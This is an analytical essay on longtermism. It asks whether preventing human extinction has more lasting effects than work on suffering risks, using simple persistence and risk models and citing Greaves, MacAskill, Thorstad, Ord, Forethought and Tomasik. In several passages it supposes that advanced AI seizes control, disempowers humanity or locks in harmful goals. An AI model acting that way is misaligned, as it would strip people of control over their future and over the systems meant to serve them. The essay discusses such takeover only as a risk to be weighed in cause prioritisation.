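# Persistence assumptions in the case for reducing suffering risks and the case for preventing extinction

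## The two arguments and what it means for an effect to last

Longtermism is the view that people alive today should give great weight to how the far future goes, because most beings who will ever live will probably live then. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that at least 10²⁴ beings are still to come. This figure is a probability-weighted average over possible futures, and most of it comes from the chance that civilisation spreads beyond Earth. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they also give an estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years.

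Either number matters to a decision today only if the decision will still make a difference when those beings are alive, and most decisions won't. Two groups of longtermists think they have found exceptions. One works to prevent human extinction, because if humanity survives the present dangers, the whole future remains open to it. The other hopes to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale by changing values, laws and technologies while they are still easy to change. A common objection to the work on suffering is that values and laws drift, so whatever people achieve now will be gone long before it could matter, whereas extinction is permanent. The strength of this objection depends on how long each kind of benefit lasts and on what has to stay true in the meantime.

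### Extinction risk, existential risk, suffering risk

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. For example, a laboratory-made virus could infect and kill everyone. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" broadly, for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so humanity would not go extinct in their sense by slowly turning into such descendants. Whether an unrelated civilisation would later replace humanity is a separate question.

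Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A catastrophe can therefore be existential without causing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives examples that include a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes, and an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans around much as humans keep giant pandas.

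A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann's (2017) longest example concerns artificial minds. If some future computer programs can suffer and are economically useful, companies could run them in enormous numbers, either not noticing the suffering or not caring about it. This would not require malice. Baumann models the example on factory farming, which came from cheap technology and indifference. By 2020, factory farming was killing about 70 billion land animals a year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Other s-risks involve malice, such as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology, and some involve no agent at all, such as the suffering of wild animals spread across many planets.

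(Definitions vary a little. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), sets the threshold relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, and not relative to the past. In a very large future the two can come apart, because an event could exceed all past suffering and still be a small part of what is to come. Baumann compares with the past, and so does Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*.)

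Some existential catastrophes are also s-risks, but an event can be one without being the other. Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. A permanent and cruel world government would be both. As an example of an s-risk that is not an existential catastrophe, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The event would barely reduce the future's potential, since there would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

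### Two arguments for acting early

Both groups have to answer the same doubt, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis. If someone chooses one action over another today, the expected difference between the two resulting worlds may shrink as later events override it, perhaps so fast that only the near-term effects matter. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is true of many decisions, but they offer a method for finding exceptions.

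The recipe relies on persistent states. A persistent state is a large set of exact conditions the world could be in at a single moment, such that once the world is in the set, it will in expectation stay there for an extremely long time. The world can still change a lot within the set. For example, "humanity exists" covers both the Bronze Age and the present day. Suppose two or more persistent states differ a lot in value, the world has not yet settled into any of them but might do so in the foreseeable future, and people can now change the odds. Then an action that shifts the odds has a lasting effect, because the states themselves last.

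Greaves and MacAskill's leading case is extinction. They call human non-existence "a persistent state par excellence", because the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. They also consider human existence a persistent state, because humanity's expected lifespan is vast. This case fits the recipe a bit loosely, since humanity already exists and the action is to keep the world in that state. If lives are on average well worth living, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth a great deal. Reducing near-term risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves a million lives in expectation on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, and ten quadrillion on the main estimate.

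In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes the same argument about existential catastrophes in general. They could happen in our time, they would rule out any later recovery, and concerted action could prevent them. A proponent can add that the work requires very little foresight. It requires predicting that there will be people in the year 50,000 and that their existence will be good on balance, but not how they will govern themselves.

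The two groups disagree about that last proviso because their values differ. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, many are mixed, and some contain unprecedented suffering. The more weight someone gives to suffering compared with happiness, the worse the lottery looks, and the more reason they have to improve the tickets before buying more. This disagreement is separate from the question of persistence, since someone can agree that preventing extinction has a permanent effect and still doubt that the effect is good.

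The argument for early work on suffering has the same structure. In its beginner's guide, the Center on Long-Term Risk starts from the worry that s-risks may depend on factors about which people today will remain ignorant, so that nobody can tell which actions reduce them. But suppose the world could soon enter one of two persistent states, one much more prone to s-risks than the other. It might, for example, come under the lasting control of AI systems whose goals permit mass suffering. If an intervention foreseeably makes the safer state more likely, its supporters only have to predict fairly near-term events, because the state's persistence makes the effect last, as it does with extinction.

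The guide also describes another route, which is to help future generations prevent s-risks themselves, since they will know far more about the dangers. Its main candidate is a moral norm against actions that risk immense suffering. This route depends less on any single turning point, but the norm must still be in place when the danger comes. For the route through persistent states, the guide acknowledges two difficulties: identifying which states are more prone to s-risks, and preventing the world from gradually sliding into a bad state after it has avoided entering one suddenly.

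Supporters of this work also argue that it can achieve a lot for the effort it takes. Very few people do it, so the best opportunities are probably still open, and avoiding the worst outcomes may take less precision than achieving the best ones. These are reasons to think that a small effort can change something, but they don't show how long the change would last.

### The claimed asymmetry

Human extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, because no later generation is left to reverse it. Good values and safeguards, however, can be lost. A parliament can repeal a law, a company can drop a safety feature from its next AI system, and grandchildren may not share their grandparents' sympathies. If the benefit of early work on s-risks depends on things like these, people have to maintain them for as long as the danger exists, which could be a very long time.

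Many longtermists have concluded from this that extinction is the only event whose effects people can predictably influence over millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes as common the view that survival should come first because efforts to improve the future wash out and extinction is the exception. In its 2026 paper, Forethought uses "persistence skepticism" for the claim that everything except the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually washes out. Forethought rejects this claim, mostly because it expects advanced AI to make some institutions and values far more durable than any in history. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that extinction is an exception.

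Stated this way, the contrast is persuasive but ambiguous, because "permanent" could describe either extinction or its prevention. Extinction is permanent, but preventing it once doesn't rule it out later. A little arithmetic shows the difference.

### How a difference fades

Ord suggests drawing the value of humanity at each moment as a curve running into the future, and a second curve for how things would have gone without the action. The area between the curves is what the action achieved. An effect washes out when the curves come back together.

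The simplest model with this behaviour has two states. The action brings about state A, and without it the world would have been in state B. Time runs in equal periods, which could be years or centuries. In each period, a world in A has a chance *a* of moving to B, and a world in B has a chance *b* of moving to A. These chances are the exit rates of the two states. The model is an illustration, since the real world has more than two states, its exit rates change over time, and nobody has measured them for anything of this size.

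We can compare two copies of the world, one that starts in A because somebody acted and one that starts in B because nobody did. At the start, the gap between their probabilities of being in A is 1. After one period, the first copy is still in A with probability 1 − *a* and the second has moved to A on its own with probability *b*, so the gap is 1 − *a* − *b*.

Later periods work the same way on whatever gap is left. Call the gap *g*. The first copy has an extra *g* of probability sitting in A, and a share *a* of that leaks out to B. The second copy has an extra *g* of probability sitting in B, and a share *b* of that moves up to A. Each flow closes the gap a little, so every period multiplies it by 1 − *a* − *b*. After *t* periods:

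difference remaining = (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ

To get the total, add up what remains in every period from the start onwards. Each term is the one before it multiplied by the same fixed factor, and a series like that adds up to 1 divided by one minus the factor, which here gives:

total duration = 1 / (*a* + *b*) periods

The difference fades gradually, and its total value is the same as if it had stayed at full strength for 1/(*a* + *b*) periods and then vanished.

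For example, a country might pass a law that protects artificial minds from cruel treatment. If each period is a year, *a* is the yearly chance that the country loses the law, and *b* is the yearly chance that it would get such a law anyway if it had never passed this one. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of losing the law (*a*) | Chance of getting it anyway (*b*) | Difference left after 100 years | Total duration |
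|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 100 years |
| 1% | 4% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 0 | 4% | 1.7% | 25 years |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | no limit |

The first two rows have the same chance of repeal. In the first, more than a third of the difference remains after a century. In the second, almost none does, only because a country without the law would probably have passed one by then. In the third row, nobody ever repeals the law, but the difference its campaigners made is still nearly gone within a hundred years.

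So a difference can vanish either because the world loses the gain or because the world would have reached it anyway. Debates about washing out tend to focus on the loss. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder distinguish the two in their framework for valuing long-term effects, where a feature's "persistence" is how long it lasts and its "contingency" depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the second row of the table, the law survives for 100 years on average, but the difference it makes adds up to 20 years.

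Hardly any action decides the world's state outright. An action that raises the chance of starting in A by one percentage point makes a hundredth of the difference, and that hundredth fades at the same rate. Exit rates can also change. Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 4% for 30 years, and then both fall to zero. At that moment 21% of the original difference remains, and it remains forever, because each state has become an absorbing state, one that the world never leaves. Longtermists use the word lock-in for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, and the drop to zero is an extreme case. If a lock-in is coming, an early safeguard only has to survive until then, not for a million years, but it must also be something the world would otherwise still have lacked when the lock-in came.

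### What each argument has to assume

For extinction, let A be the state in which humanity exists and B the state in which it doesn't. Then *b* is the chance that humans come back, which is close to zero without any assumption about politics, culture or technology. This is the best-supported part of the asymmetry, because it means that preventing an extinction makes a lasting difference to whether humanity exists.

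If what matters is that *some* civilisation exists in this part of the universe, then *b* is larger. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left, provided that most other mammals survived whatever killed the humans. If no successor evolved here, it puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at roughly even. A 50% chance spread evenly over 500 million years makes *b* about one in seven million per century, which is negligible for nearly any purpose. But a civilisation among the stars could last for trillions of years, and a replacement that arrived a few hundred million years late would miss only a tiny fraction of that time. Forethought suggests that replacements as good as humanity could reduce the value of preventing extinction by something like 75%.

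With *b* at zero, the duration of the benefit is 1/*a*, where *a* is the chance that humanity dies out later. The permanence of extinction does not make *a* small. At 1% per century, the benefit of preventing an extinction today adds up to 10,000 years, which is twice the length of recorded history and a hundred-thousandth of the time Earth may stay habitable. Hutchinson also concedes in her post that an extinction some decades later would cancel the effect of preventing one now. Those who expect a far longer benefit usually assume a "time of perils", meaning that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

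The usual statement of the asymmetry therefore compares two different probabilities. "Extinction is permanent" is a claim about *b*, the chance of leaving the bad state, while "a safeguard can be lost" is a claim about *a*, the chance of leaving the good one. Because survival can also be lost, extinction work has no automatic advantage on *a*, and its advantage is on *b*.

For suffering risks, *b* has no default value and varies widely with the proposal. If A is a world with wide moral concern for artificial minds, *b* is the chance that such concern would have spread without today's advocates, perhaps because the minds argued well for it. That chance might be high, which would be good for the minds but would weaken the claim that starting early makes a lasting difference. If A is a world whose AI systems have some protective design feature, *b* is the chance that later engineers would have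 added the feature for their own reasons. If B is a cruel regime that really is permanent, *b* is close to zero by definition, just as it is for extinction. The argument then depends mostly on whether such a regime is possible and whether preventing one now stops another from forming later.

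## Preventing an extinction event

Suppose terrorists engineer a virus that would kill everyone on Earth, but an inspector finds it before they release it, so people go on living and having children. The case for preventing extinction assumes that this benefit will last whatever happens next, but something else might kill everyone a century later. Another civilisation might also have taken humanity's place if the virus had been released, or humanity might go on to build a future that is worse than extinction.

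### How long survival lasts

Ord devised a simple model of how later dangers affect the value of surviving the present one. Sittler (2018), whom later papers cite as Thomas Adamczewski, developed it further in *The expected value of the long-term future*. The philosopher David Thorstad then used the model to raise an objection to longtermism in *High risk, low reward*.

In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has probability 1 − *r*. To get the value of the next century as well, it has to survive twice, and so on:

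value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Thorstad uses a risk of 20% per century, which is close to what many people who worry about extinction believe. At an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in 2008, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which comes to 4, so the entire future, with no fixed end date, is worth only four centuries like this one.

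Now suppose that somebody halves this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises from 80% to 90%. Getting through is worth five centuries, namely this one plus the four that follow on average. Ten percentage points of five centuries is half a century. More generally, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fr* to the chance of survival, and survival is worth *v*/*r*:

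value of the cut = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The gain does not depend on the risk *r*, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but proportionally less future to save. If *r* starts at 2%, getting through the century is worth fifty centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century.

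By ordinary standards, *fv* is still large. Reducing this century's risk by 1% is worth a year of life for the whole world. But the model undermines the claim that such work is worth astronomically more than anything else people could do.

The result also depends on treating a halving of risk as the same achievement at every level of risk. Sittler's reason is that the last few percentage points are probably the hardest to remove. But the inspector in the example stopped a single virus rather than reducing the risk by some fraction. If the virus would certainly have killed everyone, she saved the full *v*/*r*, which is five centuries at a risk of 20%, a hundred at 1% and a thousand at 0.1%. (This is also the 1/*a* of the two-state model when humans never come back.) So someone who thinks the world is more dangerous should expect to gain less from stopping any single danger.

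This makes a large difference to longtermists' estimates. Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate is that cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ saves a million lives, which assumes ten thousand future centuries with ten billion lives in each. If humanity instead faces a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, avoiding extinction now gains only five centuries on average, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, and the same cut saves 500 lives.

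Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks a published estimate for pandemics in this way. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had calculated in 2017 what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. On one of their estimates of the risk, between 0.005% and 0.014% per century, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad adds the other things that could kill everyone:

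| How long the programme lowers biological risk | Cost per year of life if total risk is 20% per century | Cost if total risk is 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| In every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| In this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

The top right cell matches the original figure only by coincidence. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, based on what the charity evaluator GiveWell says its best health charities achieve. By that standard, three of the four cells look like poor value, although many governments would still pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life.

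The table also shows that when total risk is 1%, a programme that lasts forever is a hundred times as cost-effective as one that lasts a century. Laboratory inspections and treaties must be maintained, just as a law protecting artificial minds must be. People who compare "permanent" extinction work with "fragile" work on values often overlook this need for maintenance, because they consider the averted catastrophe but not the programme that averts it.

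In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán counts in years instead of centuries and varies how long an action keeps the risk down. He suspects that such effects rarely last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually. With constant risk and constant value, cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level for five years is worth about four hours of life for the whole world. A cut that lasts 50 years is worth a little under two days, and one that lasts 2,000 years is worth about 16 days. The 2,000-year cut lasts 40 times as long as the 50-year cut but is only about nine times as valuable, because humanity is less likely to be around to benefit in later years.

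### Why the danger would have to pass

Thorstad tests several changes that supporters of extinction prevention could make to the model's assumptions. One is that people today can lower the risk in all future centuries at once. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth forever is worth only five ninths of a century, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Another is that later centuries will be better than this one, which may add enormous value, but only if the risk is already low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

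The change that works best is the time of perils, an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth roughly:

*fr* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of a safe future

The first factor is the extra chance of surviving this century. The second is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and the third follows from the earlier formula with the new, lower risk. (The full expression has another term for value during the dangerous period, but that term is never larger than *fv*.) With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, a cut of one tenth is worth this many centuries:

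| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Preventing an extinction event therefore has a high value only if the danger passes soon and very little remains afterward. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

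The largest estimates require a much lower risk than the table allows for. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting as long as Earth may stay habitable, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who accept these estimates put today's risk at 20%, which is roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

Thorstad doubts that anything will bring such a drop. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. For instance, if all countries acted as one, they would care about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to those countries.

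Another argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model implies that rich societies will eventually spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. His main objection is that in the model the risk comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Some safety technology is dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally.

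Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies in distant star systems might protect against one, but settling them is many millennia away.

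These are good objections to three arguments, but in a footnote Thorstad sets aside a fourth, that advanced AI may end the dangerous period, for example by putting the world under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is now probably longtermists' main reason for expecting lasting safety, so his objections address less of the case for it than they seem to.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, begins with this gap. A nuclear war could happen in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons, so that risk accumulates. But people will go through the first development of superintelligent AI only once, and if they survive it, that danger may be over. A benign superintelligence might then permanently suppress the other dangers. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why the figure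 wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was a subjective judgement.

According to the same reply, a constant risk also leads to absurdly confident predictions. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. If that rate never changes, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Nobody knows the rate well enough to be that confident. But uncertainty about a constant rate isn't enough to support the astronomical estimates, because *fv* is the same for every value of *r*. The uncertainty must also include a real chance that the risk is high now and will be low later.

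Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends partly on where the danger comes from. Sittler suggests that if a few causes, such as wars and pandemics, produce most of the risk, then a civilisation that has survived for a thousand centuries has probably dealt with them, and its risk is low. But invention might be more like Bostrom's urn, in which each ball is a discovery and a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If there is always another dangerous technology to discover, the danger never ends. Even if their number is limited, humanity might not survive them all. With 500 dangerous technologies and a 1% chance of extinction from each, its chance of survival is about 0.7%.

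The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely to justify work on preventing extinction. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario a 1% chance should still value the cut at 160 centuries, which is 1,600 times its value under constant risk.

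Thorstad answered in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He says anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of these scenarios must have tiny probabilities, because they can't all be true. The version of the time of perils that produces astronomical values combines several strong claims: the risk is now 10 to 20%, it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay there without exception for a million years or more. He sees no reason to start by giving that combination a probability of 1%. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration. He added that *High risk, low reward* had called the evidence for the time of perils inconclusive, which doesn't make the hypothesis negligible.

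Yetter-Chappell is right about that, and nothing in Thorstad's paper would justify a probability as low as one in a million. But someone still has to argue for whatever probability is used. Assuming that the safe future is ten times safer makes it ten times as valuable, but also less probable. If each tenfold increase in safety lowers the probability by less than a factor of ten, the case rests mainly on the most extreme scenarios, which people understand least, because they dominate the total expected value.

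Muñoz Morán uses more realistic models. If extinction risk is 20% over the next hundred years and then about 1% per century until the year 10,000, an action that halves all extinction risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. He also models a return of high risk, for instance because humanity has to leave a dying sun or meets hostile aliens, and finds that a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 20 to 25%. Many such periods would lower it much more. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving each one, a single extra period removes a fifth of the value that lies beyond it, and ten remove almost nine tenths. Growth matters most in his tables. If the time of perils is real and value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space, the same action is worth about six million times as much as it is with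 constant value.

So the benefit of finding the virus is astronomical only if a very long period of safety follows. Something has to keep that period safe, perhaps an AI that never loses control or a civilisation that never again builds something it can't handle. Either one requires an assumption about persistence of the kind that critics find implausible when advocates for reducing s-risks make it. Extinction work still has one advantage, because the inspector's work can benefit from the safe period without her having to create it or know what form it will take.

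### Who would live here otherwise

The value of survival also depends on what would happen if humans went extinct. Forethought discounts this value by about 75% because another civilisation might replace ours. That figure follows if another species has a 50% chance of replacing humans and, if none does, aliens have a 50% chance of doing so. The region would then stay empty with a probability of 25%, and if the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction matters only in those cases.

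These estimates are guesses, but they apply fully to the engineered virus, because it kills humans and not other mammals. A disaster that wiped out all life on Earth would leave only the aliens, so the discount would be about 50%.

The discount also depends on the replacements being exactly as good as humans. If they would be half as good, the discount falls to about 38%. If they would create as much misery as humans would create value, saving humanity is worth 175% of what it would be if nothing replaced humans. Determining whether extinction work is worth a quarter of the usual figure or nearly double therefore requires comparing human civilisation with civilisations that nobody has ever seen. The usual argument avoids this comparison by leaving out the replacements, so it requires only that a future with people be better than an empty one.

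Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, compare humans with aliens and favour humans. What people would value after careful reflection probably depends on human biology and culture, so descendants of humans are more likely than aliens to share those values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that this should change pessimists' views more than optimists'. Someone who expects humans to do harm in space will probably expect aliens to do even more, and so has a reason to want humans to survive.

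If aliens would replace humans with a probability of 75%, they would have to do at least a third more harm than humans for human survival to reduce the expected total. That isn't a large difference, but it isn't obvious that aliens would be that much worse. Civilisations with unfamiliar values might be no crueller than humans, and those that start hundreds of millions of years later may reach fewer planets.

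The possibility of replacement matters even more for AI takeover, which people often list alongside pandemics as an extinction risk. An AI that disempowers or kills humanity would probably build its own civilisation. As Forethought points out, preventing the takeover therefore changes who shapes the future rather than whether there is a civilisation. Preventing it is good for the long term only if the AI's civilisation would be worse than one under human control.

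Most people will think that a future under human control would be better than one under AI. But someone who says that only survival has predictable long-term effects can't use this judgement, because it is a prediction about how good a civilisation will be. Forethought compares it to predicting whether the distant future would go better under American or Chinese dominance. A sceptic could answer that futures under human control resemble one another more than any of them resembles a future under AI. Forethought replies that human-controlled futures probably still differ enormously in value.

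Preventing an AI takeover also makes a lasting difference only if no later AI takes over instead. A takeover would have permanent effects only if the AI systems kept their goals for as long as their civilisation lasted. Anyone who fears such permanent effects already accepts that goals can persist for a very long time, and so can't reject work on s-risks on the grounds that all values eventually drift.

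### Whether the survivors could still choose

Another defence of survival, the option value argument, seems to require very little foresight. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can decide whether to settle space, stay on Earth or even end civilisation. They will know more than people do today and will have had longer to think about ethics. So even someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good has a reason to keep the choice open.

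Brauner and Grosse-Holz support extinction work, but they find that this argument adds little to the case for it. They focus on the option of not settling space because they think most of the future's value or disvalue lies in space. To use the option well, future people would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusions even if settlement were very profitable, and coordinate well enough to stop every group from leaving, since a single group can settle space on its own. Failing at any of these could lose them the option, so a little moral progress doesn't help.

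The option is available mainly in futures where it matters least, because people who meet all these conditions would probably settle space fairly decently if they did settle it. The worst futures are more likely to have indifferent or malicious rulers, human or artificial, who would make a worse decision than people could make today.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put its value at 0.07, in arbitrary units, when the 90% range for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If that range comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, people who called off every bad future and no good one would add about 0.22, about three times their estimate.

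*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises the same objection. The inhabitants of a terrible future are unlikely to have the will or the power to reflect together and stop, because a world that could do this probably wouldn't have become so terrible. Averaging over all futures can hide this problem. If 60% of all futures contained people who would stop if they saw that things were going badly, but only 1% of the bad futures did, the option to stop would prevent almost none of the harm.

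The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who has written about priorities for people most concerned with preventing suffering. According to the option value argument, these people should leave the problem to wise and careful descendants. Gloor objects that if such descendants are in charge, most of the bad futures have already been averted. He worries more that things could go wrong by accident and pass a point of no return while nobody compassionate is in control. He doesn't dismiss option value entirely, because some risks would remain even after long reflection, and later generations may discover considerations that change which risks matter most.

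Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, describes two ways the choice could disappear while civilisation survives. People might start settling space before they have reflected enough, and the distances between their settlements could then make it very hard to agree. Alternatively, AI systems might permanently disempower humans. In both cases humanity avoids extinction but loses the choice, so the argument gives no special priority to preventing extinction.

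Option value therefore depends on persistence too. The inspector who stops the virus today preserves a useful choice only if people with decent values are still in power when the choice comes up, which might be centuries later. Even a wise generation's decision not to settle space would be as fragile as any law against cruelty, because every later generation would have to uphold it and a single successful launch could undo it. If there is a 1% chance each century that somebody breaks the ban, it has only about an even chance of lasting 69 centuries.

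The argument is weaker still for someone who cares mainly about reducing suffering, because survival keeps the bad options open along with the good ones. One commenter on the option value post calls this "option disvalue". Another doubts that careful reflection would prevent the worst outcomes even if humans stayed in control, because many people endorse harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness.

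The option is also limited if suffering is all that counts and space would otherwise stay empty, because future people who stop can at best return to zero, where extinction would have left things. To do better, they would have to relieve suffering that would exist without them, such as that of wild animals or of beings under a crueller replacement civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count this possibility in favour of survival, but it again depends on people with the right values having power at the right time. The option value post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and doesn't conclude that anyone should consider increasing the risk of extinction.

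## Spreading concern for beings that might suffer

A charity might persuade people to care about the suffering of animals and of computer programs that may be able to feel. Its hope would be that centuries from now, when somebody decides whether to run trillions of such programs in miserable conditions, enough of the people with a say will object. Until then, no law or machine preserves this concern, so each generation has to teach it to the next. This makes the effect of spreading concern more vulnerable to fading than that of any other proposal for reducing s-risks.

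### Tomasik's comparison

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and artificial minds, argued in a 2013 essay on his website Reducing Suffering that spreading values often does more good than preventing extinction. His example, which has little to do with suffering, is a character named Bob who wants the future to contain the most pleasure possible. Bob's ideal is a universe full of "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Few people share this ideal, and many would find it boring or horrifying.

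Let *P* be the chance that humans settle space, *N* the number of people competing to shape the result, and *U* the number of those who want utilitronium. If each competitor has an equal chance of deciding everything, the chance of utilitronium is *U/N*. If they divide the resources equally instead, *U/N* of the resources go to utilitronium. Bob scores an empty universe at 0 and a universe full of utilitronium at 1, and he thinks that whatever other people would build is worth almost nothing. So for him the future is worth *P* × *U/N*, and he can work on either factor. If he raises *P* by *X* per cent or *U* by *Y* per cent, he gains:

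extinction work = *X* × *P* × *U/N*

values work = *Y* × *P* × *U/N*

Bob should therefore choose whichever percentage is larger. (Tomasik describes *X* as a cut in extinction risk, but in the formula it must be a percentage increase in *P*.) Tomasik thinks a multimillion-dollar organisation would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1%, because much of the risk is beyond anyone's control. Nearly everyone also wants to survive, so governments will spend billions on preventing extinction anyway. A similar organisation promoting a rare idea could plausibly increase the idea's supporters by 1%, 5% or 10%, which would make values work at least ten times as good as work on extinction risk.

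The advantage shrinks as an idea becomes popular. If 50 million of 500 million competitors already want utilitronium, gaining 50,000 converts increases their number by only 0.1%. This counts against campaigns for animals, since many people already care about animals to some degree. Campaigns for digital minds start from a smaller base.

### How much of the gain has to last

Later extinction risks don't change this comparison. They lower *P*, but *P* multiplies both sides, because new supporters achieve nothing in a world without people. Fading values, however, affect only one side. Let *k* be the fraction of the gain in support that still remains when people decide how to use space, compared with what would have happened without the campaign. Values work is then worth *k* × *Y* × *P* × *U/N*, and it beats extinction work only if:

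*k* > *X/Y*

If the figures are 0.1% and 1%, *k* has to exceed 0.1, so the campaign can lose almost nine tenths of its effect and still be the better option. If it wins 10% more supporters, *k* only has to exceed 0.01.

How long that takes depends on how much of the difference each generation passes on. If each 25-year generation passes on 80%, a tenth remains after about 260 years. At 90%, the same decline takes about 550 years, and at 50%, about 80 years.

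Tomasik acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that *U/N* is the share of supporters in the far future, which may grow by itself or fall back after somebody raises it. So his *Y* strictly already includes *k*, and his 1% is a claim about the distant future, not about how many people a campaign can persuade. He defends it by saying that values seem permanently malleable to some degree, so a lasting change of a few per cent isn't implausible. That defence is much weaker than the one he has for the claim that an organisation could persuade 1% more people now.

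The threshold rises if Bob sees some value in what other people would build. Tomasik calls this value *E*. Extinction work saves those futures too, so when *U/N* is small the condition becomes:

*k* > (*X/Y*) × (1 + *E* ÷ *U/N*)

The table keeps *X* at 0.1%.

| Share who hold the value (*U/N*) | Value of other futures (*E*) | Increase in supporters (*Y*) | *k* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 0.1 |
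| 1% | 0.001 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.011 |

In the third row, values work loses even if its effect never fades, unless support keeps growing after the campaign ends. Tomasik answers that it is easy to multiply the number of people who hold a rare value. If one in 100,000 of 500 million people hold it, that is 5,000 people, and an organisation might well double that number, as in the last row.

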